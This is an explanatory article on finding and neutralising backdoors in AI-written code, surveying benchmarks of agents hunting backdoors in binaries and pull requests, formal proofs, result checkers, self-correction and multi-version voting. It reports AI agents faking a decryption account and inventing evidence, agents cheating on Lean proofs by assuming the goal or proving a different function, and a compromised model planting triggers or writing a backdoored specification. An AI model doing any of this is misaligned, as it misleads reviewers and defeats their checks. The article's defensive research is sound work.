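Even without the trigger, a reader can see that the hash-guarded access check grants requests on a condition that isn't in the specification. In other programs, a reader can show that outside data reaches a dangerous operation. For example, a web server might pass text from a request to the operating system's shell, which runs it as commands. By tracing that text from the line where it arrives to the line that runs it, a reader shows that a stranger could take over the machine. A reader can also check where a constant came from. `STORED`, a 256-bit number in the access check, has no visible source, and neither did the point Q in Dual EC.

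A reviewer who reads the web server's code can easily demonstrate what they found by sending the server a harmless command. No such demonstration is possible for the access check, so a reviewer who rejects that program is applying a rule about what code to accept.

### The rule against unexplained code

Under this rule, a reviewer accepts a piece of code only if its author can say which part of the specification requires it and the reviewer can check the answer. In an ordinary review, the reviewer accepts code unless they find something wrong with it.

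The rule works equally well for triggers of any length. An author who lengthens the trigger from 64 bits to 256 multiplies the number of possible triggers by 2¹⁹², but the reviewer still reads the same two lines. The rule might also have stopped the xz backdoor, whose author kept most of the malicious code in two compressed test files. A reviewer who asked how to recreate those files, and got no good answer, could have rejected them without understanding what they did.

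The drawback is that legitimate code also contains hashes, odd constants and special cases. A login program normally stores a hash of each password and compares it with the hash of what the user types, so its central line looks just like the backdoor in the access check. The code for SHA-256 contains 64 arbitrary-looking constants. A printer driver may treat one model differently because of a defect somebody reported ten years ago, and the programmer who knew about it may have left.

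Some explanations are easy to check. If the author says that `STORED` is the hash of the administrator's password, the administrator can type the password and see whether that line accepts it. If it does, the reviewer can be confident that no other trigger matches, because nobody knows how to construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone can recompute the 64 constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. The explanation for the printer driver is harder to check because the reviewer may need the printer. An AI author can produce a fluent reason for any line in seconds, so a reason that nobody can check is very weak evidence that the line is harmless.

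The rule doesn't catch faults in code that has a good reason to be there. The route planner needs an estimate of the remaining distance, and the reviewer has to study the estimate closely to learn that it is sometimes too high. The rule also misses faults where a check is absent, such as a web page that never confirms who is requesting it, because there is no line to question.

### The BinaryAudit experiment

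Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, tested whether AI agents notice such code when they have only the compiled program. They added backdoors by hand to four open-source programs: the web server lighttpd, the network server dnsmasq, the remote-login server Dropbear and the load balancer Sozu. They then compiled the programs and gave the files to agents along with standard analysis tools, including Ghidra, a decompiler that reconstructs approximate source code from machine code. In most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

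The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks, compared with 44% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' false positive rate, the share of clean files in which they reported a backdoor or another problem that wasn't real, was 28%.

In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor in lighttpd that ran commands from an undocumented field in a web request. It first searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the system functions each of the program's libraries used and found that one library could run shell commands. The model traced this to a function called `li_check_debug_header`, decompiled it and confirmed that the main program used it. The researchers had meant to remove function names like this from the files, but this one remained. The model's output described a "debug header" function that runs commands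 as a classic backdoor pattern.

The dnsmasq backdoor was just as crude. Dnsmasq hands out network addresses, and the messages it receives carry numbered options. The researchers invented an option 224 and added seven lines that passed its contents to the shell. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and its call to the shell. But dnsmasq also has a legitimate feature that runs a script when it hands out an address, and the model concluded that the call was probably part of that feature. The explanation was reasonable, but the model moved on to other functions without tracing the command back to the incoming message, which would have disproved it.

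Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It reported that one of the servers would execute whatever a user typed after a certain command-line option, but the program reads that input as a number and never executes it.

Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide the backdoors, and think a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily. The same models would therefore probably score below 49% against a careful attacker. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, by Quesma, the software company that ran the test, ranks 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 49%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 reached only 18% at its highest setting, compared with 46% for GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

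### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a reviewer reports 49% of the backdoored programs and 28% of the clean ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then

> (0.001 × 0.49) / (0.001 × 0.49 + 0.999 × 0.28) ≈ 0.00175

or about one in 570. If a person takes ten minutes to check each alarm, they will spend about 95 hours for each backdoor they confirm, and slightly more than half of the backdoors will never have raised an alarm.

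A customer could save those hours by rejecting every program that raises an alarm, but would then lose 28% of the programs without backdoors. The share of backdoored programs among those accepted would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400.

The 49% is the best model's score, while the 28% is the rate for the tested models in general. Quesma gives both rates for two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a false positive rate of 17%, so about one in 350 of its alarms would be real. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. That is much more promising, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all 33 had been clean files, raising no false alarms on them would show only that the false positive rate was probably below 9%, and at 9%, one alarm in 200 would be real.

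Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false positive rate below 0.001%. With the same 49% detection rate, 98% of alarms would then be real. To demonstrate such a low rate, somebody would have to run the tool on about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

The share of backdoored programs matters too, and one in 1,000 is only an assumption. Whatever the share, an alarm from this reviewer multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.49/0.28, or 1.75, and a clean report multiplies them by 0.51/0.72, or about 0.71. If a customer initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 50%, an alarm raises it to 64% and a clean report lowers it to 41%.

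### Newer models and obfuscated programs

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does, and agents became much better at it during 2026. Finding a hash-guarded trigger in a compiled file requires this skill, because the hash function appears there as unlabelled arithmetic. In April, *CREBench* (2026) tested eight models on 432 reverse-engineering challenges built from 48 standard cryptographic algorithms. The best model scored 64 out of 100, and human experts scored 92.

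By October, the best models could understand at least some small programs as well as people could. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two programs that human analysts had already studied, and scored each model on how many of seven key points it understood about each program. The models could read the code but not run it. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did as well as the top human group on both programs, to within a margin of one point.

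The two programs were small, and the agents' approach may not work on large ones. The human analysts kept rereading functions, while the strong agents jumped around the program, read as much as they could and rarely reread anything. The agents' approach works only while what they have read fits in the model's context. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, Doria and colleagues found that between 2% and 39%, depending on the type of program, were too large even for a model that can take in a million tokens (word fragments).

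Giving an agent more time does not necessarily help. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded how far nine models got on 88 puzzles. On the hard ones, the agents usually mapped the program's structure but then got stuck working out what the code computed or which conditions an input had to meet. Larger budgets and more reasoning effort fixed few of these runs.

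Attackers can also obfuscate a program to make it harder to read. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a benchmark of 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch, each with about 17,000 lines of code. The researchers compiled most of them both with and without protection, such as code that stays encrypted until it runs. Each file came with six tasks. Protection reduced the average number of tasks solved from 4.69 to 2.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.33 to 0.32 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10. The obfuscation stopped nearly every tested model but barely lowered the best one's score, although it made the work more expensive.

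Some of these tasks closely resemble searching for a backdoor's trigger. The agent receives a compiled adventure game and has to activate hidden behaviours that a player would never reach in normal play. It submits a list of moves, which a program replays to check whether the behaviour occurs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 3.57 of the six tasks on average, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 2.69. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which often refused tasks on safety grounds, produced no gradable attempts at the games. Without its safeguards, it completed all six tasks in 88% of its attempts across the whole benchmark.

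These results are impressive, but the benchmark was designed so that every task had a solution. If an attacker puts the hidden behaviour behind a hash check, an agent can at most report the unexplained comparison.

Obfuscation also makes legitimate programs look suspicious. Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protection, spent a couple of weeks in 2026 asking Claude agents to recover hidden text from protected programs. The agents often succeeded, but they never undid the protection. Instead, they copied out the decoding code and ran it separately. Some of the programs also contained legitimate checks for debuggers and other signs of tampering, which the agents described as typical of spyware or of malware controlled by a remote server. Once an agent adopted such a theory, it kept to it for the rest of its analysis and sometimes invented evidence for it.

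Quarkslab's agents sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. One found a file containing the answers, then wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. Quarkslab calls the trial exploratory and gives no success rates, so the trial shows what can go wrong but not how often. A reviewer who receives an agent's report should ask for evidence they can check, such as the path data takes through the program.

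### AI review of source code

Reviewers of AI-written programs often have the source code, and may see it as a pull request (a proposed set of changes to an existing project). In October 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* by Yang, Yang and colleagues tested eight models as agents on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The agents could read the whole project but received no hint about the flaw, and they got credit only if they explained its cause.

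The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Four models (Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5) each found about three quarters, with no statistically significant difference between them. GPT-6 Sol found 76%, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, the eight models found 91% and missed 23 flaws. They would have missed far fewer if their mistakes had been independent, so even models from different companies tend to miss the same flaws.

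In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. In one case, a nine-line change to the download tool curl made the program use memory it had already released. All eight agents reported something in that file, and four of them described nearly the opposite flaw, that the program failed to release the memory.

On average, the agents found about half of the errors in program logic and nearly three quarters of the memory errors. The backdoor in the access check is a logic error, as are most hidden passwords and special cases. But the agents did better when the cause of an error lay in a single file, as it does with this backdoor.

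#### Why models dismiss what they see

A study at Airbnb suggests that models often see the relevant code but stop too early. For *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) collected vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed and fixed. When three models were given the pull requests that had introduced 40 of them, GPT-5.5 found 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 18%. When the models searched for 49 vulnerabilities in the code as it stood just before each fix, Sonnet found 71%, GPT-5.5 61% and Opus 37%.

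With so few cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus on pull requests is statistically reliable. The agents' logs are more informative. Sonnet sometimes noticed a risky piece of code but assumed that a security check on a neighbouring function covered it too. In another case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both read code that let a caller skip an authorisation check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

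For 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus did not try to open a file and reported no problems. Most of these were small changes, such as a single altered parameter, which is worrying because a backdoor can be very small. The instructions were partly responsible, because they put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching theoretical problems. All three models also missed leaks that they could recognise only by knowing which data Airbnb considered internal, information that was not in the code.

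#### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

Neither of these studies measured false alarms, but *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did, using 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones. The researchers adapted most of the malicious changes from real security repairs, either leaving out part of the repair or removing an existing protection. They used the full repair as the harmless version.

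The researchers recorded whether a reviewer blocked each malicious change and, separately, whether it identified the right flaw. On the 31 changes that both systems reviewed, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the flaw in only 16. The researchers' own system, PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. The difference was largest for missing checks. Both systems blocked nine of the 14 such changes, but CodeRabbit identified the flaw in three and PRGuard in nine. A reviewer has to learn from elsewhere in the project that a check should be there to identify it as missing.

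Blocking a change for the wrong reason keeps the backdoor out only temporarily, because the author can fix the reported problem and resubmit the change with the backdoor still in it. Under the rule against unexplained code, the reviewer would only need to say which lines need a justification, but those lines must include the ones that contain the backdoor.

On a larger set of 63 malicious changes, PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 78%. It also wrongly blocked four of 50 harmless changes, or 8%. At these rates, if one change in 1,000 were malicious, about one block in 100 would be justified. That share is over five times BinaryAudit's, though reading source code is also an easier task. The false positive rate may be lower on everyday changes, since the harmless changes in the test all dealt with security. The measured rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only 50 changes.

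### Human reviewers

The flaws Yang and colleagues collected had all got past the projects' own checks and into the finished software. The collection leaves out any flaw that a human reviewer caught before the project accepted the change, so the results don't show that AI finds 78% of flaws and people find none. A fair comparison has to give people and models the same code, with flaws chosen independently of who missed them.

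OpenAI made such a comparison in 2024. It trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, using programs in which people had inserted bugs and recorded each one, so the researchers knew what a good critic should find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the paid human reviewers, although the reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task.

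The reviewers were contractors with some Python experience, and they sometimes lacked knowledge of a program's subject. OpenAI says they do not represent the best that people can do. The study is good evidence that a customer should not rely on a generally competent programmer to catch a planted bug. It is weaker evidence about security specialists, or about bugs that act only on a rare trigger.

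The human analysts in the comparison by Doria and colleagues are closer to specialists, and the models matched the best of them but did not beat them. The task was to understand two programs, though, and nobody had hidden a backdoor in them. The human results come from an experiment with 48 participants in *Decompiling the synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), which also found that analysts did better with the help of a language model.

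None of these experiments measured how often professional reviewers catch a deliberately hidden backdoor in source code. Individual cases are weak evidence of that rate. Even Demir became sure about the malicious code of July 2026 only after running it.

Reviewers can read more carefully when they have less to read, and two releases of a program may differ by more lines than anyone could check one at a time. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, a tool that examines each change or release for backdoors and shows a person the code it flagged. In tests on PHP, releases differed by an average of 2.1 million lines, and LILY's reports contained 11. For the file server ProFTPD, LILY reduced 121,000 lines to 12. Every report included code that revealed the backdoor. A person still has to judge whether the flagged lines have an innocent explanation, and Claude Opus 4.6 got that judgment wrong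 for dnsmasq even though it was looking at the right function.

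## Making a program safe without finding the trigger

A customer can guard against a backdoor without finding its trigger or knowing whether a suspicious line is innocent. The program's author can prove that it is correct on every input. Without such a proof, the customer can check each answer as it arrives, disguise the inputs so that the program almost never receives the trigger, or compare the program with others that somebody else wrote.

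### Formal proof

A formal proof is a proof written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Rocq and Lean are two widely used systems for this. For the original access check, the specification becomes a mathematical statement:

> For every 64-bit number n, allow(n) is true if and only if n is in the register.

The clean version has a short proof. Adding the two lines with the nineteen-digit number makes the statement false, so the author can't supply a valid proof.

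Hiding the trigger number behind a hash doesn't help the author keep a backdoor. The author would have to prove that no number outside the register hashes to `STORED`, and nobody knows how to do that even when no trigger exists. The author therefore has to delete the lines that check the hash, and the customer doesn't need to know whether they contained a trigger.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel that took about twenty person-years to verify. Language models now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

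The researchers started from tests that the libraries' developers had written for fuzzing. They compiled each test together with its library, adding checks that turn an illegal memory access into a crash. For each compiled program, software generated the statement that it never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote each proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checked it. The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

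### What the specification leaves out

The backdoored access check never crashes, and its author could prove that. The author could also prove that the program outputs "yes" for every number in the register, because the backdoor only makes it accept one more number. The customer has to require a proof of the other half of the specification too, that the program outputs "no" for everything else. An attacker who knows the specification can put the fault in any behavior it leaves out.

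Lim and colleagues show how easily this happens by accident. In their example, a library lets other programs read a block of data in pieces. The library should limit each read to the bytes that remain, but it uses the size of the whole block as the limit. The fuzzing test reads only once, when the whole block remains, so the two limits are the same and the proof that the test never crashes is correct. But if a program reads a 64-byte block in two pieces of 40 bytes, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

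Their remedy is a more general test that can turn its input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about that test covers every program that uses the library correctly. Lim and colleagues wrote such tests for 29 libraries and published them as challenges, because proofs about call sequences of any length are much harder.

Describing what a program should do, beyond not crashing, takes more thought. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Lorica's *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) describes a proof that lean-zip, another compression program, always recovers the original data when it decompresses a file it compressed. This guarantee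 is excellent for ordinary users, but it doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor would never produce, so a decompressor that misbehaved on one specially made file could still satisfy it.

Sometimes the specification itself contains the backdoor. A proof could show that a program follows the Dual EC standard exactly, but anyone who knew the secret relation between the standard's two constants could still predict the program's output.

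If an AI model writes the specification as well as the program, it can add "or the hash of n equals `STORED`" to the specification and prove that the program obeys it. So somebody still has to read the specification. It is a single sentence for a program like this, but it can run to many pages for larger programs, and a reader may not notice that a sentence is missing.

### Proofs written by AI agents

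*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 projects adapted from real software, asking them to write both the code and the proofs in Lean. People had reviewed the projects' 2,705 specifications in advance. With a limit of 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting fully completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

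GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but an unfinished project gives the customer much less than 87% of the protection of a finished one, because one unproved statement is enough for a backdoor. The agents had the most trouble with statements that an output accounts for all the relevant inputs. The missing half of the access check's specification is a simple statement of this general kind.

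The graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's remaining specifications as cheating. They had guarded against several tricks that someone planting a backdoor could also use. An agent can assume the statement it was supposed to prove. It can also use a Lean feature that attaches separate code to a function, so that the proof covers one version of the function while the computer runs another. An attacker could use this feature to prove the clean access check correct and deliver the backdoored one. The graders copied the agents' work into a fresh version of each project, accepted only approved assumptions, and screened for mismatches between the code the proof covers and the code that runs.

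A customer must do the same, and must also trust the proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement, and recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean proofs. Code outside the proof can fail too. *FVSpec* (2026) cites a blog post describing how fuzzing lean-zip with AFL++ exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

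A proof can also leave a gap when it covers only a simplified model of the program. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had an AI translate one of the company's software kits into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, consider the bugs real and the method useful, but point out that such a run does not establish that the original code is correct. The translation could omit a backdoor that is present in the original.

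If a proof covers the compiled program, the customer doesn't have to trust the compiler. An attack like Thompson's would then fail even without diverse double-compiling. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program in x86 machine code, which most PCs and servers use.

### Checking each result

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's answers one at a time instead of proving the whole program correct. Their checker is a separate program that runs after every answer. It almost always accepts if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always rejects if the answer is wrong. A backdoor may remain in the program for years, but when somebody uses the trigger, the checker will almost always catch the wrong answer.

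A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how little work this can take. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, and returns C. The customer wants to know whether C really is the product AB:

1. Choose a list r of random zeros and ones, with one entry for each column of C.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
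4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a backdoored program has changed the 50 to 51. The four possible lists give:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
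| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

One trial misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d. Once every random bit except the one that multiplies d is fixed, changing that bit from 0 to 1 changes the total for d's row by d. That total can be zero for at most one of the two values, so the trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

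This bound holds for every wrong answer, including the one the program gives on its trigger. Random testing catches a backdoor only if a test input happens to trigger it, and the attacker can make that as unlikely as they like. Here the chance of catching a wrong answer depends only on the random choice of r, which the customer makes after the program's answer is fixed.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the standard method takes about a billion multiplications. Each trial takes about three million, so twenty trials add about 6% to the work.

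The list r has to stay secret until the program has answered. If the program had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could change the 50 without being detected. Blum and Wasserman (1994), in *Program result-checking*, suggest storing random choices in advance to make checkers fast enough for real-time systems. Their aim was reliability, so a customer guarding against a hostile program would also have to prevent it from accessing the stored choices. They also adapt checkers to real-number arithmetic, where rounding makes even correct results differ slightly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. A backdoor can hide an error of that size.

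A rejection gives the customer the trigger, since A and B are the input that produced the wrong answer. The customer then needs another way to compute the right answer, and an attacker can still use the trigger to cause delays.

Some programs can output evidence that makes their answers checkable. A satisfiability solver, for example, can output a solution to a formula if it finds one, or a record of its reasoning if it finds that none exists. A much simpler program can check that record. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents built checkers for such records and formally proved the checkers correct. One was as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its type. The customer can then use a large, untrusted solver and rely only on the small checker.

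For the access check, the only obvious checker is another lookup in the register, which repeats the whole program. For the route planner, a checker can quickly confirm that a trip visits every stop, but not that it is the shortest possible.

A checker also checks only the program's output. Someone who decompressed every file that the backdoored xz produced and compared it with the original would have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor did its harm in the SSH server. The customer therefore has to run an untrusted program in isolation, where it can only return an answer.

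### Correcting the answer without knowing where the fault is

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs is enough to compute the right answer on any input. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed this in 1990. The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Instead of running the program P on x, the customer picks a random r and computes

> P(x + r) − P(r)

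If both answers are right, the difference is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

Suppose P should multiply its input, a number from 0 to 100, by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. All arithmetic wraps around at 101. For an input of 20, the right answer is 39, but 20 is the trigger, so P outputs 0. The customer picks r = 55 and runs P on 20 + 55 = 75 and on 55, getting 20 and 82. The difference is 20 − 82 = −62, which wraps around to 39, the right answer.

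The method fails here only if r is 0 or 20, since P then receives the trigger in one of the two runs. If P errs on a fraction ε of inputs, each run errs with probability ε, because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. So for any x, the corrected answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε. For a single trigger among 2⁶⁴ inputs, that is about one in 9 quintillion.

Repetition helps when errors are more common. If ε is 1%, a single corrected answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. The majority of eleven corrected answers, each computed with a fresh r, is wrong less than once in 30 million trials.

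The same idea works for functions that are harder to compute than multiplication by 7. Many cryptographic systems raise a fixed number to the power x and take the remainder after dividing by another fixed number. For this function, f(x + y) = f(x) · f(y), so the customer divides the two answers instead of subtracting them.

The customer must first know that ε is small. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore pair each corrector with a tester, and the customer can make both as reliable as they like (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). For a linear function, the tester picks random x and y and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that nearly always passes must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs. That function may be the wrong one, since a program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 would also pass, but the customer can rule this out by checking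 that the corrected answer for 1 is 7.

All this assumes that the program keeps no memory between calls. If P has stored its last input, 75, and now receives 55, it can subtract, detect the trigger 20, and choose its second answer so that the difference between the two answers is what the attacker wants. To prevent this, the customer can reset the program after every call, or run two copies on machines that cannot communicate. Each copy then receives one random number, which contains no information about x. The customer also has to keep testing, because a program that begins to err on most inputs on a certain date will have passed every earlier test.

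### Removing backdoors from trained models

Two of the researchers who had proved that trained classifiers can contain undetectable backdoors later used self-correction as a defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares self-correction to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Its main example resembles the bank's loan program, but the buyer is a tax authority and the model flags fraudulent tax returns.

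The mathematics starts with a simpler case, a model that estimates the tax due from n figures, where the right amount is close to a linear function of those figures. Goldwasser and colleagues draw two random returns that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, chosen so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible return. The model is accurate on nearly all returns, so it is probably accurate on both. The defender runs it on them, draws a line through the two answers, and reads off the value at the suspicious return. The defender then repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. Subtracting a random return from the suspicious one instead may give an impossible return, with a negative income for example, or one from a small region where the attacker has corrupted every answer.

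The number of runs doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no examples with known answers. Training a new model would take at least on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within a given margin, the basic method needs a model that is usually accurate to within that margin divided by 20n. With 100 figures and a margin of $100, the model would have to be accurate to within 5 cents on nearly every return.

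An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the real data is harmless. The magnification is much larger for curved relationships. If the right amount depends on products of pairs of the 100 figures, the magnification is on the order of 160,000.

For some yes-or-no functions, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. These functions include decision trees that reach each answer after checking at most log₂ n of their n yes-or-no inputs. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples in polynomial time, so for these trees, cleaning a suspect model should be easier than training a new one.

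Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker pick the trigger, whereas Christiano and colleagues assume it is chosen at random. In return, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct answers come from nature and have a known kind of structure. Without structure, the answers on other inputs can't be used to work out the answer on the suspicious one, and cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training one from scratch. The company's register is a list of ten thousand unrelated numbers, so self-correction can't help with the access check.

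### Comparing independent versions

A customer can also use N-version programming, in which several authors write the same program, every version runs on every input, and the customer takes the majority's answer. If one of three authors has planted a backdoor triggered by the nineteen-digit number, the other two versions outvote it the first time anyone uses it. The disagreement also reveals the trigger, although it may be unclear which version is at fault when the outputs are hard to judge.

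In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common designs and similar ways of reasoning.

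In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They paired 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial screening. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

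Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. These programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which has a radius of 13. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this, as 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

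Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which two correct programs would always outvote. Failures from the shared mistake were harder to remove. About 32% of the possible groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each, which suggests that in nearly all of them at least two members had made the same mistake.

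Accidental bugs shared between versions matter less for a deliberate backdoor, because honest authors have no reason to write code that fails on one attacker's secret number. But the versions may share a backdoor if their authors aren't independent. If a customer asks the same compromised model for all three versions, the model may plant the same trigger in each, and repeating the request also repeats any prompt cue it contains. Using models from different developers makes a shared backdoor less likely.

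An attacker can also exploit a mistake that honest authors often make. If two of three versions contain the circle error, the attacker can make the vote return the wrong answer just by supplying points that expose it, even though nobody planted the error.

Versions of a program can also disagree harmlessly. Some of the versions that Ron and colleagues tested compared angles in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results when an angle was very close to the limit. Two route planners may also return different trips of the same length. The customer has to define which differences to ignore, and a backdoor can hide within them.

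### Which software each method suits

Formal proof suits components whose task can be specified briefly and exactly, such as access checks, compression libraries and cryptographic routines. It is the only one of these methods that can establish that a program is safe before it runs, so it is the natural choice where a single wrong answer would be disastrous.

Result checking suits programs whose results are easier to check than to compute, including solvers, sorting programs and large matrix calculations. Self-correction applies more narrowly, to modular arithmetic and some other functions with strong algebraic structure. It works for a trained model only if the quantity the model predicts also has such structure.

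Independent versions best suit programs such as payroll systems, tax calculations and engineering simulations, which have definite answers but often no quick way to check them. Writing a program three times used to be a luxury, but AI models have made it cheap enough for many ordinary business programs. The customer still has to pay to run every version.

None of these methods suits a typical website as a whole, because nobody has written down everything it should do, and two teams given the same brief would produce sites that differ on every page. But its developers can isolate the login, the payments and the code that decides who may see which data, and then prove those parts correct or duplicate them. A backdoor in the rest of the site would then have to get past an isolated, well-tested component before it could do serious damage.
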